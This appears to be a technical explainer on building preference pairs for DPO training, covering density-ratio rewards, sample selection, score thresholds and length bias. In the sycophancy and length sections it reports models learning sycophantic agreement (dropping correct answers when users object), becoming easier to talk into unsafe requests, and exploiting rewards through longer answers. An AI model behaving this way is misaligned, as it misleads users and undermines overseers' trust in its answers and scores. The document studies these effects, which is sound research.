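Pairs that raise the score can also change the student's behavior in unexpected ways that the score doesn't show. Pairs from Search-R1, another family of search models, raised the student's average F1 over seven benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.7. On a sample of MuSiQue questions, though, the student went from verifying information in 57.2% of cases to 5.3%, and from adapting its searches in 23.6% to 88.9%. Pairs from Qwen3 models had the opposite effect on both behaviors. The training method, ORPO, also makes the student imitate the chosen responses, so the contrast with the rejected ones may not explain all of these changes.

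### The reward that fits the labels best

These side effects are easier to understand after working out which reward best predicts labels assigned by author. Let $p_C(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen author writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_R(y\mid x)$ the same for the rejected author. Now take a pair whose labels are hidden, with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. Either the chosen author wrote $y_1$ and the rejected author $y_2$, or the other way round. If both orders are equally likely beforehand, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen response is

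$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

(leaving out the prompt to keep it short). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt. No other reward predicts the labels better. It is called the log density ratio, and it measures how typical a response is of one author rather than the other. Quality enters only where it helps to tell the two apart.

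For example, suppose the stronger model opens 20% of its answers with a summary and the weaker model 5%, regardless of everything else in the answer. A summary then adds $\ln(0.20/0.05)\approx1.39$ to the reward, whether or not anyone finds it useful, and leaving it out changes the reward by $\ln(0.80/0.95)\approx-0.17$.

Putting this reward into the formula for DPO's ideal policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

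At the optimum, the student starts from its own original style and exaggerates whatever distinguishes the chosen author from the rejected one, rather than matching the chosen author's style. A smaller $\beta$ makes the exaggeration stronger. Real training stops well before that point, but the formula helps explain how training on pairs with two and three bold sections could lead to 81.

A model trained on these pairs can pick up any systematic difference between the stronger and weaker models' answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that building a whole dataset from two models risks adding spurious biases throughout it. In several of its experiments, training on pairs from large and small Qwen3 models changed average benchmark scores by only −1.0 to +1.6 points.

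In Geng and colleagues' experiments, a harmful difference between the two Qwen models may have transferred to the student. The 3-billion-parameter model was easier to talk into answering unsafe requests than its smaller sibling, and its average score for resisting such attempts was 57.6, against 71.1 for the smaller model. After training on pairs of the two models' responses, the student's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suspect that the difference between the two models caused the drop, but training on the original Tülu data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts that both datasets share are probably responsible for much of it.

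### Sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that unwanted traits transfer. Sycophantic agreement means abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" They measured the rate of sycophantic agreement as the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

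In the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Olmo 3, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The later reinforcement learning barely changed it. In about 125,000 of the DPO pairs, the chosen response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Another 125,000 or so pairs used responses from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

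Blank and colleagues retrained the model on the author-labelled pairs alone and got a rate of 35% (38% in the appendix to their paper). With the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%. Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy, though. It also cut the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 13.6% of the time, about as often as the student did before DPO. Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gave in only 0.6% of the time. DPO exaggerated this difference between the two models, as it had with the bold sections. Copying Qwen3-32B's rate would have hardly changed the student's. Supervised training on the chosen responses from the full dataset raised the student's rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods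 that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO did.

To test the density-ratio argument more widely, Blank and colleagues trained students on responses from 15 pairs of models in the Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Llama 3 families. In each pair, $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of sycophantic agreement for the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ roughly measures how strongly the labels favor sycophancy, and it explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$).

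Stronger models are often more sycophantic, so some of this correlation may reflect ability. The results are mixed. In the Olmo 2 family, the smaller model gives in more often, and the student also gave in more often when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses (17.9%) than when the larger one did (11.9%). This is consistent with the student learning sycophancy from the chosen model. In the Qwen3 pair, however, the student followed the stronger model instead of the more sycophantic one. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, but choosing its responses raised the student's rate to 24.5%, while choosing the smaller model's lowered it to 6.6%.

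The explanation also has a gap, because the density ratio concerns responses to the training prompts, which hardly ever contain a user challenging a correct answer. Presumably the same weights that separate one model's ordinary answers from the other's also affect how the student reacts to a challenge, but Blank and colleagues did not trace this mechanism.

The increase depended on the kind of challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the student already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so the rate had little room to rise, and it was 96.7% afterwards.

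### Why filtering did not remove the trait

Blank and colleagues found no pair that openly taught sycophancy, so there were no obvious pairs to delete. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. A judge model classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one response endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so judging by their visible content, the pairs should have made the student less sycophantic.

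Blank and colleagues next looked for sycophancy in the model's internal activations. They measured the average change DPO had made to these activations on the test questions, then scored each pair by how closely the difference in activations between its chosen and rejected responses pointed in the same direction. In earlier research, deleting 30,000 pairs selected with this method reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%. Here, deleting as many as 60,000 did not meaningfully reduce sycophancy.

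In a third attempt, Blank and colleagues did the opposite and tried to select the most sycophantic pairs. They measured how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of each response, and kept the 25,000 author-labelled pairs in which the instruction favored the chosen response most. Students trained on these pairs were at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs, and there was no difference under Olmo 3's own training settings. The same selection did raise sycophancy when applied to an older dataset that was not built from two fixed authors.

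Both methods rank pairs, which helps only if some pairs carry much more of the trait than others. In the Olmo 3 data, the trait seems to be spread thinly over nearly all pairs. Suppose a phrase appears in 12% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones. No single pair looks suspicious, but in 100,000 pairs the phrase appears in 2,000 more chosen responses than rejected ones. Deleting half the pairs at random leaves the gap at two percentage points, and the average difference between chosen and rejected responses sets the direction of the first training step.

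As this account predicts, students trained on more data gave in more often. The rate was 14% with a random sample of 10,000 author-labelled pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000. The 75,000-pair sample matched the rate of the full DPO model, so a developer could randomly delete more than 70% of the data without reducing the trait.

### Judged pairs from many models

The GPT-4.1-judged half of the Olmo 3 data transferred much less. The student gave in 21% of the time when trained on that half alone, compared with 35% or more for the author-labelled half. Its accuracy on the full question set was almost the same (57.2% and 57.7%).

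Blank and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tülu-3-8B, whose developers had used judged pairs from a pool of models. The model's rate fell from 11% to 7% during the original DPO stage. It rose to 27% when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, labelled by which model wrote them.

In a mixed pool, the same model can write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, so its habits partly cancel out. But stronger models' responses are chosen more often, so their habits remain more common on the chosen side. Blank and colleagues think this is why judged pairs still raised the rate in Olmo 3.

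Using different models to write the responses probably matters more than the choice of judge. When GPT-4o relabelled Geng and colleagues' pairs, it left four out of five labels unchanged, so most labels could still be predicted from which model wrote each response. A developer who wants to keep using two models can choose ones with similar rates of sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues suggest, but this only protects against traits that someone has measured.

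## Choosing which two samples to pair

When one model writes both responses, the labels can't reflect a preference for one author's habits over another's, but the developer still has to choose which two samples to pair. Developers usually draw several responses to each prompt, often five, score them with a reward model or a judge, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on stopping sampling early, describes a version that draws 16 samples and drops a prompt if all its responses get the same score.

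DPO does not take the scores as input. Cai and colleagues note that every pair starts with the same weight, so a pair scored 9 and 2 initially has no more weight than a pair scored 6 and 5. The score gap affects training only by determining which texts go into the pair.

### More samples, stranger extremes

Suppose that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $n$ scores then lies on average $a_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where

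$$a_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

with $\varphi$ the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The lowest score lies equally far below the mean.

| Samples | Distance of each extreme from the mean | Expected score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 2.33σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 3.73σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 5.02σ |
| 400 | 2.97σ | 5.94σ |

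About one response in eight scores more than 1.16σ below the mean, but only about one in 160 scores more than 2.5σ below it. With more samples, the rejected response is therefore a rarer and odder example of what the model writes.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether this hurts. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from four models, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM and trained each model with DPO on its own highest and lowest responses. Going from two samples to five helped every model. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

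| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Beyond that number of samples, the recipe no longer gave steady gains. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.9% with 20 samples, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before it declined, and the other two models showed no steady improvement.

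To find out which end of the range was at fault, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven positions allow 21 pairings, so they trained 84 policies across the four models. Choosing the response at $\mu+2\sigma$ and rejecting the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best in most cases. They repeated about half the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples:

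| Rejected response | Win rate, highest response chosen | Win rate, response at μ+2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ−2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ−σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ+σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ+2σ | 28.4 | – |

The damage comes from the bottom. Rejecting the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead of the lowest adds 7 points when the highest response is chosen and 11 when the one at $\mu+2\sigma$ is. Choosing the response at $\mu+2\sigma$ instead of the highest changes the result by less than 3 points as long as the rejected response scores no higher than $\mu$. It costs 7 points when the rejected response is at $\mu+\sigma$, which leaves only a small gap. Xiao and colleagues recommend $\mu-2\sigma$ for the rejected response. Their numbers support avoiding the single lowest response more strongly than they support that exact position, since $\mu-\sigma$ and even $\mu$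 do nearly as well when the highest response is chosen. (With 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.)

Their practical recipe takes the chosen response from all $n$ samples but the rejected one from only five of them. They describe the lowest of those five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, although on average it lies at about $\mu-1.16\sigma$. With this recipe, win rates rose for all four models as $n$ increased from 5 to 200, apart from a small drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

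It is less clear how much the extra samples help. The SimPO paper, which introduced a variant of DPO, reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO with the same starting model and only five samples. The 49.1% from 400 samples is 0.9 points above that figure, compared with 3.9 points above Xiao and colleagues' own 45.2%.

### How a scorer's errors collect at the extremes

Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six ways of pairing responses. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest loss but not the best policy. They conclude that the model overfits to outliers. To support this, they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and show that a very large gap between the scores leaves little to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DPO loss contains the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. The low loss does show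 that the responses in these pairs were easy to tell apart.

The scorer may be part of the problem. Each score is true quality plus an error, so the response with the lowest score tends to have both low quality and an error that lowered its score. If errors account for 30% of the variance and both parts are normally distributed, the error lowers the lowest score by an expected 0.35σ with 5 samples and 0.89σ with 400, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The expected true quality of that response also falls, from 0.81σ to 2.08σ below the mean. Errors of this kind make large samples less efficient than they look, but the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is still worse on average than the lowest-scoring of 5.

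Rare, large scoring errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of a model's responses have some harmless oddity, such as an unusual answer format, that makes the scorer give them a very low score. At least one such response will appear for about 5% of prompts with 5 samples each, 63% with 100, and 98% with 400. Whenever one appears, it ranks last and becomes the rejected response. With 400 samples, nearly every rejected response therefore has the oddity, and DPO trains the model to avoid it.

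The same arithmetic applies if the response really is terrible, for example because it repeats one line until it reaches the length limit. The label is then correct, but most of the dataset teaches the model to avoid a failure that occurs once in a hundred answers. A developer can find out which of these is happening by reading a few dozen of the lowest-scoring responses.

Scoring errors should also be concentrated among the highest-scored responses. A scorer that overrates confident or flattering answers will give its top score to the most extreme example among 400. Xiao and colleagues saw little harm on AlpacaEval from choosing the highest-scored response, but AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model. If it has the same biases as ArmoRM, the benchmark would not reveal the problem.

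### Quality of the chosen response against size of the gap

Pan and colleagues argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They start from the formula for DPO's ideal policy given earlier, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are now a response's probabilities among all chosen and all rejected responses. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in text that hardly ever appears in chosen responses, the ratio $p_C/p_R$ is nearly the same for both sets wherever it is large. Replacing one kind of bad answer with another should therefore change little.

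They also consider a version of DPO with fixed chosen responses in which the current policy writes the rejected ones throughout training. While the margins are small, all pairs have a weight near one half. The average gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own samples is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

So the push away from rejected responses roughly cancels, leaving something close to supervised training on the chosen ones. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised training.

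In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Geng and colleagues trained for delta learning. They collected five responses per prompt from several sources, ranked them with a reward model, and varied one response in the pair at a time. The table gives their averages over three runs on UltraFeedback prompts. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics.

| Chosen / rejected | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
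|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

The chosen response matters more than the rejected one mainly on a general chat benchmark, where changing the chosen response moves the win rate by almost 11 points and changing the rejected one moves it by about 3. In mathematics, changing either response moves accuracy by 1.8 points.

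A better chosen response usually also widens the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In the cleanest comparisons, the chosen responses stayed the same and only the rejected ones changed. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another dataset, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Raising the chosen responses' average reward by 2.17 points, with the gap almost unchanged, added 8.7 percentage points to the win rate. They also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 percentage points from a wider gap at "constant" quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons weren't equally good.

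They then replaced 10% or 20% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the student itself. With good chosen responses, the 10% mixture raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor ones, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Using 20% was no better in either case, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points in the mixtures with good chosen responses. A little on-policy data therefore improved on good chosen responses alone but didn't substitute for them.

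These findings are compatible with delta learning, where the student improved even though the chosen responses were no better than its own. Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs, which set a low-quality response over the worst one, also doubled the win rate, from 12.7% to 25.8%. A model can learn a good deal from the difference between two mediocre responses, and better chosen responses can add to that. Both groups also agree that widening the quality gap within a pair stops helping much after a point.

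The disagreement is really about whether the chosen responses set a ceiling. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a trained model to do much better than them, and note that with $\beta=1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, DPO's ideal policy is exactly the distribution of chosen responses. With the usual smaller $\beta$, it goes further. Suppose the reference model checks its work in 20% of answers and the chosen responses do so in 30%. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy gives answers with and without a check these relative weights:

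$$0.2\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^{10}\approx 11.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{10}\approx 0.21$$

It therefore checks its work about 98% of the time. Real training stops earlier, but this is how a student can surpass both responses.

The quality gap alone can be enough when quality is the main consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses and the student can already produce the better behavior sometimes. Good chosen responses matter more when the student has to learn something it rarely does, or when the two responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality. For a developer sampling from one model, both findings point towards Xiao and colleagues' recipe of searching many samples for the chosen response but not searching hard for a terrible one to reject.

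### Comparing the gap with the distance between the responses

A large gap is less useful if the two texts also differ in a hundred irrelevant ways. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose dividing one by the other. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the score gap. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ counts the tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities the reference model gives them. (Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function again.) A pair with a gap of 1, an edit distance of 200 and a log-probability difference of 30 has a DCRM of 0.0010. A pair with twice the gap but distances of 500 and 100 has only 0.0006.

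Huang and Goyal trained three small models on datasets built in different ways and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with several turns. The datasets also differed in which models wrote the responses, and pairs written by the model being trained tend to have a small distance between the two responses, which raises DCRM. Some of the correlation therefore probably reflects the benefit of on-policy data.

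A better test keeps the samples and changes only the pairing. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM, instead of the widest score gap, raised the win rate of LLaMA-3.2-1B from 22.8% to 24.8% and that of Gemma-2B from 27.0% to 28.1%. The win rate of LLaMA-2-7B was 22.4% either way. Leaving edit distance out of the formula gave LLaMA-2 24.0%, which is a reason not to take the exact formula too seriously. Leaving out the score gap, and so choosing the closest pairs regardless of quality, gave only 14.8%, barely above the 12.6% before training, because minimizing all differences also removes the useful ones.

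Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences within each of 200 pairs. In pairs made from LLaMA-2's own highest- and lowest-scored responses, 42% of these differences were worth teaching, meaning that they concerned a relevant quality, such as correctness, and favored the chosen response. Re-pairing LLaMA-2's responses with DCRM left the share at 42%.

### Score thresholds in two production recipes

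Developers of released models usually add cutoffs to the basic recipe. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer TeleAI did this, and *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe for a family of Japanese models.

| | TeleChat2 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | One response from each of several other models, plus several from TeleChat models | Four from the model being trained |
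| Judge's scale | 0–10 | 1–10 (1–5 for safety) |
| Chosen response | Highest score, at least 8 | Highest score, at least 7 (4 for safety) |
| Rejected response | From TeleChat models only | Lowest score |
| Minimum gap | 2 | 2 (1 for safety) |
| Limit on length ratio | None described | 1.5 |
| Pairs per prompt | Up to 4 | Up to 2 |
| Total pairs | 98,273 | 154,561 for the 8-billion-parameter model |

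TeleAI takes the best response from any model as the chosen one, which fits Pan and colleagues' results, and uses the rejected response to correct the model's own mistakes. The drawback is that other models' quirks can appear only in the chosen responses. TeleAI limits this by preferring a TeleChat response when several share the top score. LLM-jp-4 avoids the problem because one model writes all the responses, but its chosen response can't be better than the best of four. It also limits the length ratio, which excludes pairs with very unequal lengths.

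Wang and colleagues justify the two-point gap by the instability of judges' scores, but the gap gives less protection when the highest- and lowest-scored responses are paired than when two are picked at random. If four responses are equally good and the judge's scores for them vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, on a continuous scale, two picked at random will differ by at least 2 points 16% of the time. The highest and lowest of the four will do so 49% of the time, so about half of such prompts would yield a pair with a meaningless label. Averaging four independent scores per response would halve the standard deviation and cut that share to under 3%, but it wouldn't remove a bias that affects all the scores alike.

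A minimum score for the chosen response excludes pairs in which both answers are poor. A required score gap doesn't, and because preference labels are only relative, the model may then learn from contrasts between poor answers. But a minimum score also discards the prompts on which the model never does well, where it has the most to learn, unless the developer brings in better answers from elsewhere.

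The gap requirement removes prompts for which every sample is good. A model that solves nearly every problem will get four high scores on most prompts, and those prompts yield no pair. This may be why one source of mathematics problems supplied 5,000 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model when it reasoned briefly, but 874 when it reasoned at length. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop, and their limits on length may also have contributed. Neither team's account of its preference data compares these cutoffs with others, so the values 7, 8 and 2 are conventions more than findings.

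### Near-equal pairs and very hard pairs

Near-equal pairs can be a poor choice because their labels are unreliable and the responses differ less in quality than in other ways. If quality and judging error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, a response that scores half a point higher is actually worse 40% of the time. With a lead of 2 points, that falls to 16%. Xiao and colleagues' worst result with 400 samples, 28.4%, came from pairing the highest-scoring response with one at $\mu+2\sigma$, and the training loss on these pairs hardly fell.

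Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, argue for keeping some pairs with similar scores. They score step-by-step solutions from 0 to 1 and point out that a sound solution with one arithmetic slip deserves about 0.5, while a hopeless one deserves about 0.2. Training only on obvious contrasts would miss this difference. A quarter of the pairs in their second training stage have a score gap below 0.15. Their method improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 6.6 points, but it has several other parts, including separate training in choosing a strategy, so that figure doesn't measure the value of the close pairs.

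The two results concern different kinds of pairs. Xiao and colleagues paired independent samples, which can score almost the same while sharing hardly any sentences. Mohsin and colleagues mostly paired a solution with a repaired version that followed the same strategy. The score gap is small there too, but the texts are also more alike, and the repair accounts for more of the difference between them. A small score gap is therefore a much better reason to discard two unrelated responses than two versions of one response.

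Very hard pairs, which the policy keeps ranking the wrong way round, gain influence as training goes on. Once an easy pair reaches a margin of 2, its weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, while a pair stuck at a margin of −1 has a weight of 0.73, six times as much. This directs training to what the model hasn't learned if the label is right, but it gives wrong labels the same extra weight, and wrongly labeled pairs are likely to be among the hardest.

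Developers should therefore be wary of using a single judge to find hard pairs. More elaborate selection may not be worth the effort anyway. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares ways of choosing pairs during online DPO, using the same prompts and labeling budget, and concludes that random choice is hard to improve on. Having a second, unrelated judge score the hard pairs is an easy precaution. Developers can then keep the pairs on which the judges agree, since the others are more likely to teach the model the first judge's errors.

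## Keeping length from standing in for quality

Two unrelated judges can both make the common mistake of favoring the longer answer. A model trained on their labels can then raise its reward by making its answers longer but no better, which is called length exploitation.

### Two reasons why training rewards length

If chosen responses are longer than rejected ones on average, the model learns to favor length, as it would any other feature that correlates with the label. People also tend to prefer longer responses when they label pairs. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the judgments.

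The other reason lies in the arithmetic of DPO. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose training makes every token of a chosen response about 1% more likely, which raises each token's log-probability by about 0.01. The response's total log-probability then rises by about 4 if it has 400 tokens and by about 2 if it has 200. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward rises by about 0.4 for the longer response and 0.2 for the shorter one, although the change per token is the same.

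Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO gives long chosen responses too much credit and short ones too little. This is only partly right, because a pair whose margin grows quickly also loses its influence on the model's parameters sooner. But all pairs start with the same weight in the gradient, and a longer response has more tokens whose probabilities training can change.

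The sum causes a different problem when the chosen response is shorter. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400, making every rejected token 1% less likely widens the margin twice as much as making every chosen token 1% more likely. The loss then falls fastest when the model learns to make the longer, rejected response less likely.

Lu and colleagues tested both cases with two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. Before DPO, a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. Training on the first set raised the average to 51.0, while training on the second lowered it to 40.6. Training on the second set also lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 37.2 to 6.0.

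When Lu and colleagues trained on the second set with a modified loss that counts the same number of tokens from each response, the average was 49.7. The pairs and labels were the same, so the sum over tokens must have caused most of the collapse.

### The first demonstration with DPO

Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning with a reward model tends to lengthen answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to show this for DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two human-labelled datasets. In Anthropic's dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

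These differences are small, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ made the answers even longer. In one run on the dialogues, answer length almost doubled within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate under a GPT-4 judge peaked at the same point, and further training made the answers longer without improving the win rate.

Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but that length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on answers the trained policy wrote. They conclude that the trained reward becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, as a separate reward model does during reinforcement learning.

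Some of that correlation is automatic, however. When a policy samples a token, the expected value of the token's log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the policy and the reference model at that position, which can't be negative. On average, a policy's own answers therefore get more reward as they get longer. Ferrara and colleagues measured an average log-ratio of about 0.033 per token for a small model trained with DPO at $\beta=0.1$. At that rate, a 200-token answer would have a reward of about 0.66 and a 400-token answer about 1.32, even if the model had no bias toward length. The doubled answers are therefore better evidence of length exploitation than the correlation is.

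### How automatic scoring favors long answers

The same accumulation matters when developers use a policy's implicit reward to label new pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model already trained with DPO and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. They scored the responses with the model's implicit reward and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, whereas lengths in the original UltraFeedback pairs were almost balanced.

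Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the score before ranking the samples:

$$\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

with $|y|$ now counted in characters. They searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average length difference closest to zero. At $\alpha=0.023$, the chosen responses were 21 characters shorter on average. The search is cheap because it only ranks existing samples again, without training a model for every candidate value. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of training on the new pairs.

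| Penalty per character | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 13.3 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 9.1 | 14.4 | 876 |

The model's win rate before this round was 10.7%, or 12.7% after length control. The smaller penalty shortened the answers but still raised the ordinary win rate, even though the judge tends to reward length. Shorter answers alone would have lowered that rate, so the penalty must have produced better labels. Doubling the penalty made the answers much shorter and worse.

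Length can still predict the label when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Chosen responses may be longer for requests for advice and shorter for factual questions, with the two differences canceling across the dataset. The model can then learn to write too much when giving advice and too little when answering factual questions. Chen and colleagues apply the same penalty per character for every prompt, which can't correct these opposing differences. Checking the length difference separately for each kind of prompt would reveal them.

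### Limiting, balancing and matching lengths

A simpler remedy is to drop pairs whose lengths differ by more than some ratio, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did with a limit of 1.5. This can be expensive. In MultiPref, 59% of judgments involve a length ratio of at least 1.5, and 40% a ratio of at least 2. (Samples from a single model probably differ less.)

In the remaining pairs, the longer response can still be preferred more often. The figures Ferrara and colleagues report for different thresholds imply that it won about 65% of the judgments where the length ratio was between 1.25 and 1.5. The limit therefore removes large length differences but leaves a small, consistent one, and the average gaps in Park and colleagues' datasets were also small.

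Developers can instead balance the pairs so that the chosen response is longer in half of them. If it is longer in 73%, discarding the surplus leaves 54% of the data. Developers should also check the average length difference, because the chosen response could be longer by 300 tokens in one half of the pairs and shorter by only 50 in the other. Even perfect balancing doesn't remove the sum over tokens. Half of the pairs still have a short chosen response and a long rejected one, the combination that caused the collapse in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Mixing them with other pairs seems to help, since the model trained on all of UltraFeedback averaged 52.0.

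Matching is stricter. From 16 samples, a developer picks two of nearly equal length that differ clearly in score. The length difference is then close to zero in every pair, and both sums have about the same number of terms, so matching deals with both causes of length exploitation at once. (Cutting both responses to equal length also does this, but it changes the text that the label described.)

Matching the two responses in a pair by length reduces the score gap between them, because the best and worst samples often have different lengths. It also excludes cases where a good answer has to be longer, such as a proof that needs another step. The model can still learn indirectly to write longer answers. For example, if the preferred responses contain a section of caveats where the rejected ones have other text of the same length, the model may learn to add caveats without cutting anything else.

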